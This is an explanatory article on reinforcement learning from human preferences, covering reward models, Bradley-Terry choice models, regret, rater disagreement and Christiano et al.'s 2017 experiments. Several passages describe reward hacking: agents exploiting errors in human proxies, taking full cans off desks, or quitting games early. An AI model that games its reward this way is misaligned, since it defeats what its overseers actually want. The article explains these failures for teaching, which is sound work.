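# Reinforcement learning from human preferences and human models

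## Why agents are trained against models of people

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and changes its behaviour so that later scores go up. Researchers have used it to build programs that compete with experts at Go and StarCraft, and AI companies use it to turn a raw language model, which only continues text, into an assistant that answers questions. A game of Go can be scored by who wins, but no such rule scores how useful an answer is, so people have to judge it. Other tasks, like cooking in a shared kitchen, need a second person to take part. Training on these tasks would take far more of people's time than anyone can supply, so researchers build models of people and train the program against the models.

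### The loop

*Introduction*, the opening chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, defines reinforcement learning as learning what to do in each situation to maximise a numerical reward. The learner, called the agent, is not told which action is right, so it has to try actions and see how much reward they bring. Everything outside the agent is called the environment.

The textbook's third chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, uses the example of a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. At each step the robot is in some *state*. In the textbook, the state is only the battery's charge, high or low. Here it also includes the number of cans in the robot's bin, so it changes when someone brings a can. The robot then takes an *action*: search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go back to the charger. The *reward* is one point per can, and minus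 three if the battery dies and somebody has to rescue the robot. The *transition rule* gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action. This includes how likely searching is to drain the battery and how likely someone is to bring a can. The *policy* is the rule the robot uses to choose an action in each state. In larger problems, the policy is usually a neural network.

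Finding a good policy takes practice, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose a robot earns one point per can and collects two cans on average when it searches and one when it waits. Searching on a high battery leaves it high 70% of the time, and searching on a low battery drains it completely 40% of the time, with a penalty of three points. On a low battery, then, searching earns nothing on average (0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0), recharging earns nothing, and waiting earns one point. Waiting earns the most immediately but the least over a long run. A robot that searches on a high battery and recharges on a low one averages about 1.5 points a step, compared with 1.1 if it always searches and 1 if it waits whenever the battery is low. The benefit of recharging arrives later, and the agent has to try each action many times before it can reliably estimate what the action leads to.

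In symbols, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out for readers coming from language models, the probability of a whole run τ of states and actions is

$$p_\pi(\tau)=\rho_0(s_0)\;\pi(a_0\mid s_0)\;p(s_1\mid s_0,a_0)\;\pi(a_1\mid s_1)\;p(s_2\mid s_1,a_1)\cdots$$

where ρ₀ is the chance of each starting state, π the policy and p the transition rule. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

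$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\pi}\big[r(s_0,a_0)+\gamma\,r(s_1,a_1)+\gamma^2\,r(s_2,a_2)+\cdots\big]$$

where r is the reward and γ, a number from 0 to 1, discounts rewards that come later. Training adjusts only π. The reward r and the transition rule p come from outside, and a person can be part of either.

### The person as judge and the person as partner

The robot's owners may care about more than collecting cans, and Sutton and Barto suggest giving it a negative reward when somebody yells at it. That person's judgement of the robot then becomes part of the reward, r.

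For many tasks there is no good alternative to training against a model of people, because nobody knows how to write down the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a formula over its sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly captures the intention will often produce behaviour that satisfies the formula but isn't what the person wanted. People can sometimes demonstrate a task instead, but they cannot easily do so for a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human one. It is easier for them to judge the robot's behaviour. Lambert makes a similar point about text, where telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

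Now take the colleague who walks up with an empty can. She passes no verdict on the robot. She changes what happens next, which makes her part of the transition rule. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, start from a transition function that depends on the actions of everyone present. Write it as T(s′ | s, a, a_H), with a for the agent's action and a_H for the person's. If the person also acts by some policy π_H, one can average over what she might do:

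$$p(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{a_H}\pi_H(a_H\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a,a_H)$$

This leaves an ordinary single-agent problem in which the person is part of the environment, like the rate at which the battery drains. *AvE* (2020), a paper on helping people towards goals that the agent does not know, takes the same approach. Its agent does not know the human's policy, so the transition function includes the effects of the human's actions. This approach treats π_H as fixed, but real people learn a partner's habits and adjust to them.

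Training a chat assistant can involve a person both as a judge and as a user. In the standard set-up that Lambert describes, the state is a prompt from a dataset, the action is the complete reply, and the episode ends there, so a person can only judge the reply. If the conversation continues, the user's next message is part of the next state, and training needs a source for those messages.

### Why a model takes the person's place

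Christiano and colleagues consider direct human reward impractical for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Their agents practised each Atari video game for 50 million time steps at 15 steps per second, or about 926 hours of play. Watching all the play for one game would take a person about 23 working weeks. Training took about a day because the computer ran sixteen copies of the game in parallel, each at more than twice normal speed. A person giving the rewards live would have had to follow all sixteen screens at that speed for the whole day.

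The speed gap between simulators and people has grown since then. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026) describes a simulated robot arm that runs at up to 200,000 steps a second on one graphics processor. Each second of the arm's movement takes 50 steps, so at that speed one second of computing yields more than an hour of practice, a pace no human judge or partner can match.

Some earlier systems did keep a live trainer in the loop. In two that Christiano and colleagues mention, the agent learned only during episodes in which the trainer was giving feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) limits its field to methods that keep a person involved without making the agent wait for her or needing her there all the time.

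Cost is another reason to train agents against models of people. Even when a model does most of the judging, someone has to collect the human judgements it learns from. Lambert puts the cost of good data for a language model at hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and a smaller contract at about half a million, with the data arriving in weekly batches over about six weeks. Many newer teams use another AI model's judgements instead of human data. Human partners for agents to train with are just as scarce. Carroll and colleagues recorded about 18,000 time steps of people playing together in each kitchen of their cooking game, but training an agent took millions.

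A *human proxy* is anything that stands in for a person in training or testing. Proxies for judgement replace the person who supplies the reward. The usual one is a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices to score behaviour as they would. Another is an AI judge, a language model that rates the outputs of another model. Proxies for behaviour replace the person whose actions are part of the transition rule. Examples include a model that imitates a human game partner and a user simulator, a language model that writes the user's side of a conversation.

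Later work built on three papers. Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of short video clips of an agent's behaviour, trained a network to predict their choices, and used its predictions as the reward. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to text, training a language model to summarise Reddit posts with rewards from a model that predicted which summaries people prefer. Carroll and colleagues trained models to imitate people playing a cooking game, then trained an agent to play alongside those models.

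### Copying people, and where the copy goes wrong

Both the reward model and the imitated partner are produced by *supervised learning*, which is learning from labelled examples. Each example gives a situation and its correct answer, and the aim is a program that also answers correctly in situations outside the examples. For a reward model, the situation is a pair of clips or texts, and the answer is the one the person preferred.

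For a proxy of behaviour, the situation is a state and the answer is what the person did there. This is *behaviour cloning*. Someone records people at work, and a network learns to give high probability to the actions they took, by minimising

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{(s,a)\in D}\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

over the recorded pairs D. To clone the office staff, one would log where each person was, how full the desk was and where the robot stood, together with whether the person picked up a can and brought it over. The method is old and simple, and Park and Levine describe it as the main basis of large-scale robot control today.

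The best-known weakness of imitation learning is *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations a model learned from and those it later meets. In ordinary supervised learning, we can often assume these are alike. That assumption fails for a policy because its actions determine what it sees next. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes a robot hand that closes slightly off centre. The camera then shows the object at an angle that no human demonstrator ever produced, so the network has no demonstration of what to do next.

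Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard account of how badly a cloned policy's mistakes can compound. If the policy errs with probability ε in situations like the recorded ones, it can average as many as T²ε mistakes over a task of T steps. The first mistake may come at any of the T steps, and every later step may then go wrong too, which gives the second factor of T. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a task of a hundred steps, the worst-case bound is an average of ten mistakes per task, compared with a tenth of a mistake if errors had no effect on later steps.

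Their remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation), lets the learner act, asks the expert what she would have done in each state the learner reached, adds her answers to the data, retrains, and repeats. The number of mistakes then grows only in proportion to T, provided the expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps. DAgger works, but it takes more of the expert's time, and the proxy was meant to save people's time.

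More recordings do not always help either. Park and Levine wrote scripts that imitate the style of human demonstrations and trained policies on an unlimited supply of fresh examples. On two tasks, policies that chose one action at a time still failed almost completely, while policies that committed to 25 actions at a time did well. One explanation is that small errors accumulate. Another is that people's actions depend on what they were just doing, so a policy that sees only the present state cannot reproduce them. As evidence against the first explanation, Park and Levine note that a policy that picks each action separately, but from an older observation, can match the policies that commit in advance. If the second explanation is right, it matters for any model of a person, since people who work with robots also have plans and memories.

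### What training does with a proxy's mistakes

Any model of a person has errors, which would be tolerable if they averaged out. Reinforcement learning instead keeps the policy that scores highest with the model, so it tends to select policies whose scores are inflated by those errors.

Training in simulation favors actions whose rewards the human model overestimates. In the can-collecting example, waiting really brings in one can per step, while the best policy, search and recharge, collects about 1.5. If the simulated staff bring 1.8 cans per step, the robot learns to wait, and in the real office it collects a third fewer cans than it could have. If the simulated staff were too stingy by the same amount, bringing 0.2 cans, the robot would still learn to search and recharge, and the error would not reduce the number of cans it collects.

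A proxy for human judgement can give the wrong score even when the simulated office is accurate in every detail. Suppose a reward model has learned from the reactions of staff who watched the robot pick up empty cans. They never saw it take a full can off a desk, so the model has no reaction to learn from and may well score that like any other can put in the bin. A robot that tries everything will sooner or later try this, and desks are a quick source of cans. This differs from the failure with the generous clones, where the score of one point per can was right but the simulated office was wrong.

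In both cases the problem is worse than ordinary distribution shift. A cloned policy acting alone drifts into unfamiliar states by accident, but training pushes an agent towards such states if the proxy's errors there raise the agent's reward. Carroll and colleagues write that imitated humans are "prone to distributional shift that reinforcement learning will exploit".

The problem predates learned proxies. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might find ways to capture them but still lose the game. Earning high reward through a loophole is commonly called reward hacking, a term Kaufmann and colleagues also use, and one of their examples is an agent that quits a game early to avoid losing points. Someone who writes a reward by hand can at least read it line by line, but a network's scores come from thousands or millions of learned numbers, and those scores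 are wrong mostly in situations that nobody thought to record.

The training score doesn't reveal the error either, because the proxy produces that score. The robot with the generous clones would score a steady 1.8 points a step for as long as the simulation ran. Someone would have to put it in an office with real people and count the cans to find out that the true figure is 1.

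## From comparisons to a reward: the model of human choice

A person who compares two clips just picks one, but reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward at every step. To infer rewards from these choices, researchers assume a rule, called the *choice model*, that links what a person values to which option they pick. Most work uses a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952.

### Fitting a reward to comparisons

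Christiano and colleagues apply the formula to clips by adding up the reward model's scores over the steps of each one. If the sums are R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

$$P(1\succ 2)=\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the sums. Equal sums give 50%, sums of 3 and 2 give 73%, and sums of 6 and 2 give 98%. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

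At the start the network's scores mean nothing. Training adjusts them until the formula gives high probability to the answers people actually gave, by minimising the cross-entropy loss

$$L=-\sum_{(1,2,\mu)\in D}\big[\mu_1\log P(1\succ 2)+\mu_2\log P(2\succ 1)\big]$$

over the recorded comparisons D. If the person chose the first clip, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If she called it a tie, both are one half, and if she could not compare the clips, the pair is left out. With sums of 3 and 2, the loss is 0.31 if she picked the first clip and 1.31 if she picked the second. Nobody labels the individual steps, so the network has to work out from many clips which steps people liked.

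People also make some errors even when one clip is far better, but in the plain formula the chance of an error approaches zero as the gap in reward grows. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. The prediction becomes 0.9 × P + 0.05, which lowers the 73% in the example to 71% and keeps the prediction from exceeding 95%, however large the gap.

The cap matters most when a label is badly wrong. Suppose the sums differ by 10 and the rater hits the wrong key. Under the plain formula, that label gives a loss of 10, about as much as 32 correct answers to the 3-against-2 pair, and at a gap of 20 the loss would be 20. With the cap, the loss can never exceed 3.0 (minus the logarithm of 0.05). The cap reduces the label's effect on training even more. At a gap of 10, the plain formula still pulls the two sums together at nearly full strength, while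 the capped formula pulls less than a thousandth as hard. Without the cap, if a rater mislabeled one easy pair in twenty, the fitted gap on such pairs would stay near 2.9, no matter how much better the good clip was.

### What comparisons cannot settle

Adding five points to every step's reward raises both sums in a pair of 25-step clips by 125. The difference between the sums stays the same, and so does every predicted answer, so the comparisons can't determine this constant. Christiano and colleagues handle this by shifting and rescaling the rewards to a mean of zero and a fixed spread before the policy trains on them.

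Adding a constant to the reward at every step is harmless if all episodes last equally long, but it matters if the agent can end the episode. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a grid on which each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. If 2 is added to the reward at each step, the agent gets +1 for every step it stays away from the goal, so its best plan is never to reach it. The comparisons look the same under both rewards. Knox and colleagues suspect this is one reason researchers often make all episodes the same length.

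For a language model, raters usually compare two replies to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt would fit the comparisons equally well. These constants don't affect which reply to a prompt scores best, but they mean a reply scoring 4 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a reply scoring 2 on another.

The model infers the size of the gaps in reward from people's inconsistency. Knox and colleagues show this with a gamble. A safe action brings nothing, while a risky one is equally likely to win some points or lose ten. A rater who always picks the better outcome ranks the win first, the safe result second and the loss last, whether the win is worth 9 points or 11, but the gamble is worth taking only at 11. If a rater instead errs more often when two outcomes are closer in value, the model can estimate the gap from her error rate. Under the formula,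 choosing one clip 73% of the time corresponds to a gap of one point. A noisy rater can therefore be more informative than a perfect one, provided that her errors follow the pattern the formula assumes.

### People as noisily rational choosers

The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) gives the usual reason for assuming the Bradley-Terry formula. In this model, each option has a true value, a person perceives it with a random error, and she picks whichever option looks better. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a bell-like curve, the formula gives exactly the probability that she picks one option over the other.

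Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, reach the same formula by another route. They take a person whose choices are good enough on average, within some distance of the best, and assume nothing else about her, which means taking the most random behaviour that meets this condition. Their general version covers any number of options:

$$P(c\mid r,C)=\frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c'\in C}e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c'))}}$$

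C is the set of things the person could have done, and ψ maps each one to the robot behaviour it stands for. The number β measures how reliably she picks the better option. When β is 0, she chooses at random, and as β grows, she gets closer to always choosing the best one. Bradley-Terry is the case with two options and β equal to 1.

With the formula written this way, we can get evidence about rewards from much more than comparisons. A demonstration is a choice among all the ways of doing the task. Even a row of neatly placed shoes is evidence about the reward, because somebody chose to put them there.

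The off switch is an example of this translation. Suppose someone switches off the can-collecting robot as it heads for a desk. Pressing the button stands for what the robot has done so far followed by standing still, and not pressing it stands for the rest of the planned route. If the rest of the route is worth x to her and β is 1, she presses with probability 1/(1 + eˣ), which is 95% when x is −3 and 5% when x is +3. One press therefore multiplies the odds that x is −3 rather than +3 by about 20.

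A drawback of this generality is that the designer sometimes has to guess what else the person thought she could do. The options are known when she compares two clips, but not when she uses an off switch or gives a demonstration. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to a worse estimate of the reward.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, treats Bradley-Terry as only a local approximation of human choice, since answers also reflect fatigue, instructions, expertise and disagreement about values. Even one person's answers can vary. In *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for video generators, one annotator judged the same 750 pairs of videos twice and gave the same answer on 89.7% of them. That is close to the 90.5% expected from someone who answers at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, and is otherwise consistent. But the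 overall rate doesn't show whether the annotator's reversals fell mostly on close pairs, as Bradley-Terry predicts, or were spread evenly over easy and hard ones.

Noise hurts learning even when the choice model is right. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tested learning algorithms on simulated robots, with scripted teachers in place of people. One teacher followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, another gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, and a short-sighted one put most weight on the end of each clip. The algorithms did fairly well with teachers whose answers were correct. They often did poorly with the teacher that made mistakes and with the Bradley-Terry teacher, even though the latter's noise was exactly the kind the reward model assumed.

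### Judging outcomes or judging decisions

Summing the rewards in a clip ignores where the clip starts and where it leaves the agent. Knox and colleagues think people consider both. One of their examples compares a car speeding towards a brick wall with a car that avoids a likely crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher sum because the car hasn't hit the wall yet.

They propose using *regret* instead, meaning how much the behaviour in the clip falls short of the best the agent could have done. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

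$$\text{regret}=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\big[R+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big]$$

where R is the summed reward and V*(s) is the most reward still obtainable from state s. The choice formula stays the same, with minus the regret in place of the sum.

Suppose an agent starts five steps from a goal and loses one point per step. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. The rewards in each clip sum to −2, so the usual model predicts that people are equally likely to choose either. The first clip has a regret of 0 because the agent took no unnecessary steps. The second has a regret of 4 because the agent is now seven steps from the goal and will have lost nine points in total instead of five. A model based on regret predicts that 98% of people would choose the first clip, which seems much more plausible.

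Knox and colleagues tested this with people recruited online, who judged clips of a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. The participants first learned the rewards as sums of money, including 50 dollars for a delivery and minus 50 for hitting a sheep. On 1,812 answers from 50 people, the average loss was 0.69 for a coin flip, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for the answer a person actually gave. Regret therefore describes people better than summed reward does, but most of the unpredictability remains. When Knox and colleagues trained on these answers, both models led to near-optimal driving with enough data, and regret did so more often when data was limited.

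The regret model assumes that a rater can recognise the best move, which is doubtful outside her expertise. It also takes a lot of computation, because V* depends on the reward being learned and has to be estimated again whenever that reward changes.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers what happens if people answer by regret while the software assumes they answer by summed reward. The fitted score then measures how far each action falls short of the best one available, rather than its reward. The best action scores zero and the others score less, so an agent that maximises the total still behaves well. But if the free constant lifts the best action's score above zero, the agent can again gain by taking longer.

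In ordinary chatbot training, the distinction disappears because the episode ends with the reply. The best possible reward for the prompt is the same for both replies, so it cancels when their regrets are compared, leaving only the difference in reward. The distinction could matter again for long conversations. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses regret for language models anyway, arguing that a rater judges a reply against better ones she can imagine.

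Another approach is to change how people answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) used the same delivery game and tried to get raters to compare clips by either summed reward or regret. Showing raters the relevant number beside each clip and teaching them to calculate it both worked for either measure. Changing only the wording of the question worked in some settings.

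The training did not always carry over from the delivery game to a different game. Raters taught to add up rewards still did so in the new game, but those taught regret followed it no more closely than untrained raters. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that fatigue was the cause. Closer conformity to the taught method also did not guarantee a better reward. In the delivery game, the answers of people trained to add up rewards produced comparatively poor policies. All these participants were applying a reward that the experimenters had taught them, so the experiments don't show whether people trained this way would still express their own values.

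### When the assumed chooser is wrong

Every choice model is somewhat wrong about people, so it matters how much a small error in the model distorts the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies this for demonstrations, where the software infers a reward from what people do. It proves that in tasks with continuous actions, the assumed model can be arbitrarily close to a possible person's behaviour and still produce an inferred reward that is far off. The proof constructs a person whose behaviour differs from the model at exactly the actions that appear in the data, which is unlikely to happen with a real person.

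The good news needs a condition. Roughly, as some part of the reward grows, an action that has become less attractive must not become more attractive again later. Under this condition, with θ for the numbers that define the reward, Hong and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\theta_{\text{inferred}}-\theta_{\text{true}}\rVert^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\times D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{person},\text{model})$$

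Here D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and it is averaged over the situations the person meets. The constant c reflects how strongly behaviour depends on the reward. Halving the error in the human model halves the bound.

Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game of landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed they were skilled pilots could easily infer the wrong position for the pad. The estimate of the pad's position steadily improved as the assumed model changed from a near-perfect pilot to one closer to the real players. This is encouraging, but the experiment measured only the error in the inferred reward, and a small error there can still produce bad behaviour in an environment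 that magnifies it.

Large errors in the model are more serious. In the simulations of *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly treating a biased person as noisily rational did far more harm than the biases themselves. One simulated person could see only a few steps ahead and walked to a nearby reward without noticing a larger one further off. Software that assumed normal foresight inferred that the distant reward wasn't worth much, a mistake it would have avoided if its model had included the person's limited foresight.

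Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that software cannot separate a person's biases from her values using her behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward plus a *planner*, the procedure that turns the reward into actions. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward, given a suitable planner. The same choices could come from a person who wants what she chooses and chooses well, or from one who wants the opposite and chooses as badly as possible.

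The noisy-choice formula has the same ambiguity. Reversing the sign of β and of every reward leaves each product βr unchanged, so the predicted choices stay the same. Researchers reasonably assume that β is positive, but observed choices alone cannot establish this.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior doesn't reveal what she wants. "She wants exactly what she does, whatever it is" is about as simple as an explanation can be, and a realistic account of her values and weaknesses is more complicated. The account in which she wants the reverse and always fails is hardly more complicated than the realistic one. More observations alone can't determine what she wants, so some assumptions about what counts as a mistake have to come from outside the data. People already make such assumptions about each other and often agree on them,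 so the theorem doesn't rule out reward learning.

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, show that when a person is still finding out what she likes, what an observer can learn about her preferences depends heavily on such assumptions. If we assume only that her average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, the observer can learn her best option by copying her latest choice, but cannot in general learn how much she values the others. If we assume that she keeps choosing noisily while her own estimates improve, the observer can also infer the rewards, up to a constant, from how often she picks each option. For example, if a viewer settles on watching only thrillers, the observer learns that she likes them best but not by how much. If she still picks one comedy for every three thrillers, the observer can also infer that she values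 thrillers about 1.1 points more than comedies, assuming β is 1.

### Many raters, one reward

The discussion so far has assumed one person with one set of values, but real datasets pool answers from many people, who often disagree. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give two examples from the summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected. The votes split 11 to 11 on one pair, while all 22 went the same way on another. Some of the disagreement arises because the pairs are hard to judge. The researchers on Stiennon's project agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest pairs, but on about 95% after discussing them.

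Discarding disputed pairs can make a reward model less accurate. Gooding and Mansoor trained reward models on sets of 2,000 comparisons chosen for different levels of agreement. The set with the least agreement produced the least accurate model, but a mixture of levels produced the most accurate one, ahead of the set with the most agreement. Their explanation is that a model learns mostly obvious differences from unanimous pairs.

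An even split can also mean that two groups want different things, and the usual loss treats this as indifference. This is a problem when the groups differ in how much they care. Suppose 60% of raters prefer reply A by one point and 40% prefer reply B by five. If we count each rater's less-liked reply as zero, A averages 0.6 points and B averages 2. But if every rater picks their favourite, A wins 60% of the comparisons. The fitted reward then puts A ahead by 0.4, and a policy trained on that reward gives everybody A.

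Noise can reduce this problem. If raters choose noisily, with β equal to 1, those who mildly prefer A choose it only 73% of the time, while the others almost always choose B, so B wins 56% of the comparisons. Noise stops helping when both preferences are strong. If the gaps are three and ten points instead of one and five, A wins 57% of the comparisons, although B is worth more than twice as much on average.

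In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the answers but that the reward model doesn't see, such as who the rater is. They show that when comparisons are pooled across hidden contexts, Bradley-Terry training with unlimited data and evenly drawn pairs ranks the options by *Borda count*, an old voting rule. An option's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over all the options it could be compared with.

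With only two options this is a majority vote, but a third option can change the result. Suppose 60% of raters rank A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and always beats C, for an average of 70%. So the reward model puts B above A only because C was in the data, although most raters prefer A to B. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this can give raters a reason to lie. Here, A's supporters could keep B from ranking first by claiming to prefer C to B, which would cut B's average to 40%.

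Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students applying to college. Most users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for poorer students in the United States, so the chatbot learns to leave them out. This is slightly more convenient for most users, but some students never learn how they could afford college. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. They don't claim that average benefit is always the right goal, since a small group with extreme wishes could then outweigh everyone else.

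Their remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each reply instead of a single one. They tested it on a dataset in which raters had judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, but the model wasn't told which standard applied to which pair. An ordinary reward model trained on this mixture preferred the harmful answer to 25% of *jailbreak* prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. One version of the new model cut this to 13% when replies were judged by the bottom of their range, so that a reply had to look acceptable by both standards. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, against 68% for the ordinary model. When replies were judged by the average of their range, the new model preferred the harmful answer to 32% of jailbreak prompts, so the improvement came from using the bottom of the range. These figures measure the reward models'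 choices between prepared answers; the study didn't train a chatbot with either model.

A later paper, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), reports a result that anonymous comparisons of two options cannot identify the different types of rater behind them, and that rankings of three or more are necessary. For example, if half the raters rank A over B over C and the other half rank them in reverse, every pair splits evenly, just as it would if everyone answered at random. Full rankings would distinguish the two cases, because in the first nobody puts B first.

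Reward models that predict a range of scores for each reply have a similar problem. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that comparisons alone cannot determine both the average and the spread of each reply's scores, because a large gap between averages with a wide spread predicts the same answers as a small gap with a narrow spread. The paper solves this by adding some rough labels of absolute quality. It also cites a 2025 test in which a reward model with averages and spreads performed about as well as plain Bradley-Terry.

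If a developer knows who gave each answer, they can fit a separate reward model to each person or group. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) does this and uses a jury of these models to choose between outputs. Its annotators are simulated, and each answers 20 comparisons using values the researchers wrote by hand and noise drawn from the Bradley-Terry formula. The test therefore can't show how well the method would work with people whose choices don't follow that formula.

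## Christiano et al. 2017: learning control tasks from compared clips

Before 2017, researchers had trained agents with human feedback only on fairly small problems. In TAMER, a system by Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, a trainer scores the agent's behaviour and the program learns to predict the scores. TAMER worked on tasks where an agent can find a good policy quickly. Riad Akrour and colleagues asked for comparisons of whole runs instead, and the reward had to be a weighted sum of hand-written features. Aaron Wilson and colleagues used comparisons of short clips, but in their experiments a program made the comparisons instead of a person.

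Christiano and colleagues combined real people's comparisons of short clips with neural networks. Their agents played Atari games from the screen image and controlled simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving), compared with four in Akrour's work. The researchers collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group but used less than ten times as much human time.

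### Three processes at once

The system runs three processes in parallel. In the first, the policy acts in the simulator and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the reward model's scores. The second cuts pairs of clips from this play and sends them to a person for comparison. The third refits the reward model to the answers collected so far. The reward model therefore changes while the policy is learning from it, and scores for older play become outdated. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues chose algorithms that learn only from the policy's latest play.

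Each clip lasted one to two seconds. With shorter clips, raters spent most of their time working out what they were looking at. The raters were contractors, who read a short description of the goal and then took three to five seconds per pair. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, they were told to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to break ties by its height. For Atari, they first played the game for five minutes.

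So the benchmark experiments tested whether people could communicate a goal that the researchers gave them. The instructions also told raters to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and to ignore how the agent got into its situation. This pushes people to judge clips by summed reward, as the choice formula assumes, rather than by regret.

The reward model is an ensemble of three networks. Each trains on its own random resample of the answers, in which some comparisons appear twice and others are missing, and the system averages their rescaled scores. Where the answers determine the reward well, the three networks should agree. To choose its questions, the system draws ten times as many pairs as it needs, has each network predict the winner, and sends the person the pairs whose predictions vary most. A pair is a good candidate if the networks give the first clip a 90%, 50% and 10%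 chance of winning, but not if all three predict 50%, because then they agree that the clips are about equal.

On Atari, the person answers 500 questions about an untrained policy before training starts. After that, the questions become less frequent, and the reward model trains on only the latest 3,000 answers so that it keeps up with the agent's current behavior.

The researchers also removed signals in the environments that could reveal the task without comparisons. In the standard robot simulations, an episode ends when the robot falls over. If the predicted rewards are mostly positive, falling cuts them off, so the agent learns to stay upright even if no comparison favored it. Christiano and colleagues removed these endings and added a penalty for falling to the true reward, which the agent could learn about only from comparisons. In the Atari games, they hid lost lives and the ends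 of games from the agent and blacked out the on-screen score.

### What the agents learned

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on the true reward as a baseline. They also ran their own method with a *synthetic oracle*, a program that always picks the clip with the higher true reward.

The eight robotics tasks included balancing a pendulum, swimming and running. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched training on the true reward on all eight. With 1,400 oracle answers, agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, possibly because the reward model also gives credit to behaviour that usually comes just before a reward, which makes learning easier. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as the oracle's to equally efficient, depending on the task.

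The seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons each. On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 oracle answers were enough to match or approach the results of training on the game score. On Breakout and Space Invaders, the agents improved a lot but never reached that level. Agents trained on human answers did about as well as those trained on the same number of oracle answers, or slightly worse, and often performed about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer oracle answers. The clearest failure was on Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid to change the colour of its blocks. The agent trained on human answers never beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing to watch.

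Human feedback worked better than the true reward in two tasks. On Ant, a four-legged robot, training on human answers clearly beat training on the oracle's, apparently because the instructions asked raters to prefer a robot that was standing upright. The true reward included a similar bonus, but it was less useful. In Enduro, a driving game, an agent that explores at random rarely passes another car, so it learns little from the score. Raters tended to reward any progress towards passing, and the agent trained on their answers beat the same learning algorithm trained on the real score. Its results were comparable to those of DQN, another algorithm, which learns from the score alone.

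These results with human feedback each come from a single run, while the oracle curves average five runs on the robotics tasks and three on Atari. Reinforcement learning results can vary a lot between runs, so luck may have contributed to the success on Ant and the failure on Q\*bert, though each has a plausible explanation. On two of the robotics tasks, an author gave the feedback instead of the contractors, for lack of time.

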